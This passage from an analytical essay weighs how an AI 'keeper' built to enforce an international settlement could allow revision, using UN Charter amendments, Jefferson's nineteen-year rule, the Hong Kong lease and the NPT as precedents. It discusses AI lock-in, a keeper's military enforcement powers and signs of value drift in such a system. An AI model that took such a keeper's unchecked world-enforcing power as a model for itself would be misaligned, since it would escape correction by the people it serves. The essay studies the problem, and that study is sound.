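The Assembly had more success with Libya, because the strongest states had promised to accept its decision. In the 1947 peace treaty with Italy, Britain, France, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to follow the Assembly's recommendation on Italy's African colonies if they could not settle the matter within a year. In May 1949 a plan to put Libya under British, French and Italian administration failed after its provision for Italian rule in Tripolitania fell one vote short of the required two-thirds majority. Haiti's delegate, Émile Saint-Lot, voted against it. The Assembly then recommended independence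 by the start of 1952, and Libya became independent on 24 December 1951.

The same promise covered Eritrea, but the procedure did not include a referendum there. In 1950 the Assembly recommended joining Eritrea to Ethiopia in a federation. Ethiopia abolished Eritrea's autonomy in 1962, and Eritreans fought for independence until 1991.

Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, two-thirds of the members must vote for an amendment and two-thirds must ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. With 193 members, at least 129 have to ratify, and a single permanent member can block a change that the other 192 support. Each permanent member can therefore also block any amendment that would remove its veto.

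Even so, this procedure has worked a few times. In 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen, mainly because so many new African and Asian states had joined. Of the permanent members, only China, represented by the government in Taiwan, voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. Yet all five had ratified the amendment by August 1965. Nobody could have forced them to, but they kept their vetoes, and the superpowers were competing for the new states' support, a pressure that a keeper without rivals would not feel.

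Article 109 provides for a conference to review the whole Charter. If none had met by the Assembly's tenth annual session, the proposal to call one would automatically go on that session's agenda. A simple majority of the Assembly and any seven members of the Security Council could then call the conference, and no permanent member could veto it. In 1955 the Assembly decided to hold it at "an appropriate time" and set up a committee to choose one, but the conference has never met. All five permanent members would still have to ratify its proposals, so many governments may have seen little point in holding it.

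### Why a strong state might bind itself

Libya's independence depended on a promise that strong states had made in advance. In *After Victory* (2001), Ikenberry asks why a state that has just won a great war would limit its freedom of action. He compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945, and argues that the winner can gain the consent of weaker states by binding itself to institutions. Weaker states accept its leadership because those institutions make it less likely to dominate or abandon them. The winner spends less on enforcement, and can hope that rules made at the height of its power will still favour it after it has declined.

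Suppose cooperation among states produces 100 units of benefit a year. A leading state that dictates terms would get 70 units a year while it is strong, but only 30 once others have caught up. Under agreed rules, it would get 55 throughout. If it expects to be strong for 20 of the next 50 years, dictating terms would give it 2,300 units in total and agreed rules 2,750. If it expects to stay strong for all 50 years, dictating terms would give it 3,500. In this example, the state gains by binding itself to agreed rules only if it expects to be strong for less than 62.5 percent of the period.

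Even a permanently strong state could have reason to limit itself if enforcing its dictates took many resources. If enforcement used up 20 units a year, the state would be left with 50 and would prefer the 55. But a keeper would probably need few resources for enforcement, and it would not expect to decline, so it would have neither reason to limit itself.

No government in a coalition could be sure that its partners would not capture an AI system built to enforce their settlement, or that it could correct the system later. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how groups with different values might jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise and give them the military means to enforce it. Each group could then trust an agreement that it would not otherwise expect the others to keep. The coalition could include a revision procedure in the agreement. But people outside the coalition would have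 no part in that agreement, and the rules that protect its members from one another might not protect anyone else.

Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at binding themselves because other governments can observe their debates and lobby their officials, but critics doubt that institutions can do much to restrain a state that is much stronger than the rest. The United States, for example, invaded Iraq in 2003 after failing to win the Security Council's authorisation. An AI keeper programmed to obey a revision procedure might be more reliable than a government if its builders had solved the alignment problem, but it would enforce any defects in the procedure just as reliably.

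### Jefferson's nineteen years

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, wrote to James Madison that no generation had the right to bind the next. He calculated from French mortality tables that half of the people over 21 alive at a given time would die within 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every constitution and law should lapse after that long, because most of the adults who had made it would be dead. Enforcing it longer would be "an act of force, and not of right".

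Jefferson anticipated the objection that a later generation could simply repeal a law it disliked. He answered that representation was unequal, that factions and bribery corrupted legislatures, and that every proposal had to pass various checks. If laws expired automatically, these obstacles would hinder those who wanted to keep a law instead of those who wanted to end it.

Madison replied the following February. He thought property would lose value as the deadline approached and rival parties might fight over what came next. He also argued that later generations could owe something for benefits they had received, such as the independence the war debt had paid for. And a government that had to start over so often might never win the habitual loyalty that keeps people obedient between crises.

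If the United States had adopted Jefferson's rule in 1789, its Constitution would have lapsed in 1808, 1827, 1846 and 1865, the year the country abolished slavery. In the first three of those years, the voters would have been overwhelmingly white men, so the people with the strongest objection to the Constitution would still have had no say in replacing it.

Jefferson's number also depends on how long people live. If nobody aged and accidents killed one adult in 2,000 each year, it would take almost 1,400 years for half of today's adults to die. Jefferson's rule would then allow a law to last that long.

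### Four designs for a keeper

A keeper's builders could set an expiry date for its mandate, schedule reviews or let communities leave. They could also make it resist all change except from a few approved sources. *AGI and Lock-in* calls this last design plausibly good and gives democratic voting and moral reflection as examples of such sources. The table lists voting and reflection in separate rows because they have different weaknesses.

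| Design | Could beneficiaries block revision? | Would the wronged have a say? | What would the founders fix? | What could go wrong afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry unless renewed | Not alone, if renewal needs broad support | Only if they vote on renewal | The term and what happens at the end | A stronger claimant could take over |
| Scheduled review | Usually, by doing nothing | Only if they can make proposals | The reviewers and their powers | Probably little, since the old rules remain |
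| Right of exit | Not if the keeper protects those who leave | Yes, if they can leave as a group | Which groups may leave | The new community could mistreat its own minority |
| Voting | Yes, if they have a veto or a majority | Only if they are in the electorate | The electorate and the threshold | Voters could choose something worse |
| Moral reflection | Not directly | Not necessarily, though their interests could count | The starting values and the method | One mistake could affect the whole world |

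#### Expiry

An expiry date comes closest to reproducing the effect of decline, because it removes the guarantor's support for the settlement. Suppose a hundred communities vote and any decision needs 67 votes. Under an ordinary amendment rule, 34 communities can block a change, but if the settlement lapses unless 67 vote to renew it, 34 can end it. Modelski compared global wars to elections partly because states had no scheduled way to replace a leader, and an expiry date would provide one.

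The United States Constitution of 1787 prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808 and shielded this clause from amendment until then. Congress passed a ban in March 1807 that took effect on January 1, 1808. The slave traders' protection ended on schedule, while the country was growing stronger. But the traders knew the date, and about 40,000 captives arrived in South Carolina between 1804 and 1807. The expiry also did nothing for people already enslaved.

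If the keeper stopped enforcing everything when the settlement lapsed, communities might arm themselves for that day, and the strongest could impose a worse order than the old one. The builders could avoid this by keeping the ban on war in force and letting only the allocation of land and rights expire. But then whoever held the land would keep it, because nobody could use force to remove them. Expiry would end slavery if the keeper stopped returning runaways and protected them from recapture, but it would not move a border unless the rules also provided for a new decision, such as a vote of the inhabitants.

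Britain's lease of Hong Kong's New Territories shows how an expiry date can lead to a new settlement. Britain took the lease in 1898 for 99 years. By the early 1980s banks and property buyers needed to know what would happen after 1997, so Britain opened talks with China. Britain agreed to return the whole colony, including the island it had gained permanently in 1842, because Hong Kong could hardly function without the leased land. Chinese power mattered greatly, but the lease determined when the two governments took up the question. The people of Hong Kong never voted on the agreement.

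Voters could also use a renewal to abolish all future renewals. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while the other members promise not to acquire them. Its initial term was 25 years, after which the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and states without nuclear weapons lost the bargaining power that another deadline would have given them. The review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document.

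Each renewal would give voters another opportunity to make the arrangement permanent. If they have a 10 percent chance of doing so each time, the cumulative chance reaches about 52 percent by the seventh renewal. The builders could prohibit permanent renewals, but that prohibition would itself be permanent.

Expiry also threatens good rules, including those that best support the case for permanence. A ban on slavery with a 95 percent chance of passing each renewal has only about a 36 percent chance of passing twenty in a row. It might make more sense to let allocations of territory and rank expire while keeping a short list of individual rights in force. But when the list was written, people who benefited from an allocation would try to have it included.

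#### Scheduled review

A scheduled review lets the parties reconsider a settlement while its guarantor is still strong, and the old rules stay in force until they agree on new ones. This makes a review safer than an expiry date, but those who benefit from the old rules can usually keep them by delaying. The 1955 review of the UN Charter, for example, never got beyond a committee.

A review is much more effective if the reviewers can bypass the institution they are reviewing. Every twenty years, Florida appoints a commission that can propose state constitutional amendments to voters without the legislature's approval. Voters rejected all eight of its proposals in 1978, accepted eight of nine in 1998 and accepted all seven that reached the ballot in 2018. But the governor and legislative leaders choose most of the commissioners, so the officials whose powers are under review strongly influence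 what the commission proposes.

The builders could pair a keeper with a commission of people drawn at random from every community, with seats reserved for groups that claim a settlement wrongs them. The keeper would put the commission's proposals to a vote and enforce the result. Past powers, even in decline, rarely gave weaker peoples that much access. But in a worldwide vote, an injustice to a small people could survive every review because most voters did not care about it.

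#### A right of exit

Leaving avoids that problem, because a wronged people would not have to persuade the rest of the world. In 1918 Denmark and Iceland agreed that after 1940 either parliament could ask to renegotiate their union. If three years of talks produced no new treaty, either side could end it. For Iceland to do so, two-thirds of its parliament and three-quarters of those voting in a referendum had to approve, with a turnout of at least three-quarters. In May 1944 about 98 percent of Icelandic voters took part, and nearly all chose to leave.

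The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Germany was occupying Denmark at the time. Icelanders had also approved the union in a referendum, so it was not an unjust settlement under the working definition. Still, the clause let the smaller country start the process and gave the larger one no veto. The American promise of independence to the Philippines is better evidence that a strong state will keep to a timetable.

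The Soviet Union shows the more usual problem, in which a right to secede becomes usable only when the guarantor is collapsing. For decades its constitution gave each republic that right but set out no procedure. A law of April 1990 supplied one only after Lithuania had declared independence. It required support from two-thirds of a republic's voters, a transition of up to five years and approval in Moscow. The Soviet government blockaded Lithuania that spring, and in January 1991 its troops killed civilians in Vilnius. It recognised the independence of the Baltic states that September, after a failed coup had wrecked its authority.

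A keeper could change this by protecting communities that voted to leave, so that people could secede from a strong state without a war or a foreign sponsor. The keeper would have to decide which communities had the right to secede. A rule that let American states leave in 1861 would have let eleven of them take about 3.5 million enslaved people with them. The builders could give the same right to groups within a departing community, but that would not help people who live among their oppressors and have no territory.

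A lasting keeper could let people choose which government to live under, but it could hardly let them leave its jurisdiction or choose another keeper. A community outside its control could build a rival AI or weapons of mass destruction, and the keeper would have to prevent both. When hegemons declined, by contrast, weaker states could sometimes turn to another great power.

#### Endorsed sources of change

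The design in *AGI and Lock-in* would preserve a procedure, using the same methods that could freeze a detailed set of rules. People who are very unsure about the future might want to create stable conditions for deliberation that only the results of that deliberation could change.

If voting is the approved source of revisions, who can vote matters most. Under a mandate written in 1815, a parliament of property owners might have reconsidered slavery every ten years and renewed it. The builders could give every adult in the world a vote, but they would still have to decide whether to include children, and perhaps digital minds that can copy themselves before an election. If current voters must approve any extension of the vote, those who benefit from a narrow electorate can block it. A majority can also vote to wrong a minority, so the builders may want to protect some rights from voting,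 although each protection makes mistakes in that area harder to correct.

Moral reflection could lead the keeper of an order to consider people who cannot vote. A keeper that asked whether its rules were defensible might object to slavery without waiting for a campaign, a revolt or an enemy army. No past guarantor's decline had a comparable effect, because weakness gave governments reasons to give up control but no insight into what they had done. The powerful might also care less about reflection, because they would have no vote to lose.

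Moral progress is hard to tell from a malfunction. *AGI and Lock-in* lists warning signs that a system's values may have shifted. The system might favour options that less informed versions of itself strongly reject, or express doubt about the institution's original principles. A system built to preserve the 1815 settlement that had come to oppose slavery would have shown both signs, and a cautious institution would have modified the system's design or kept it away from the arguments that had led to the change.

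*AGI and Lock-in* raises the more hopeful possibility that institutions that pursued philosophy ambitiously might all end up behaving in much the same way, whatever values they started with, perhaps because there are moral truths to discover. If so, the institution maintaining a settlement could correct itself even if it was badly founded. If not, its conclusions would depend on the values and methods its builders chose, and people who disagreed could not overrule it. Requiring a vote as well would let them overrule it, but it would also let the settlement's beneficiaries reject a correct conclusion.

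Every procedure has founders, and they are likely to protect themselves. They may also be the last people whom others can pressure. While they are building a keeper, its builders need engineers, chip factories, electricity and probably the consent of several governments. Anyone who provides one of these could withhold it unless the mandate includes a fair way to revise it. Carr's threat of force would still exist at that stage, in a milder form. Stateless peoples and most poor countries control none of these things, so they would need someone who does to make the demand for them.
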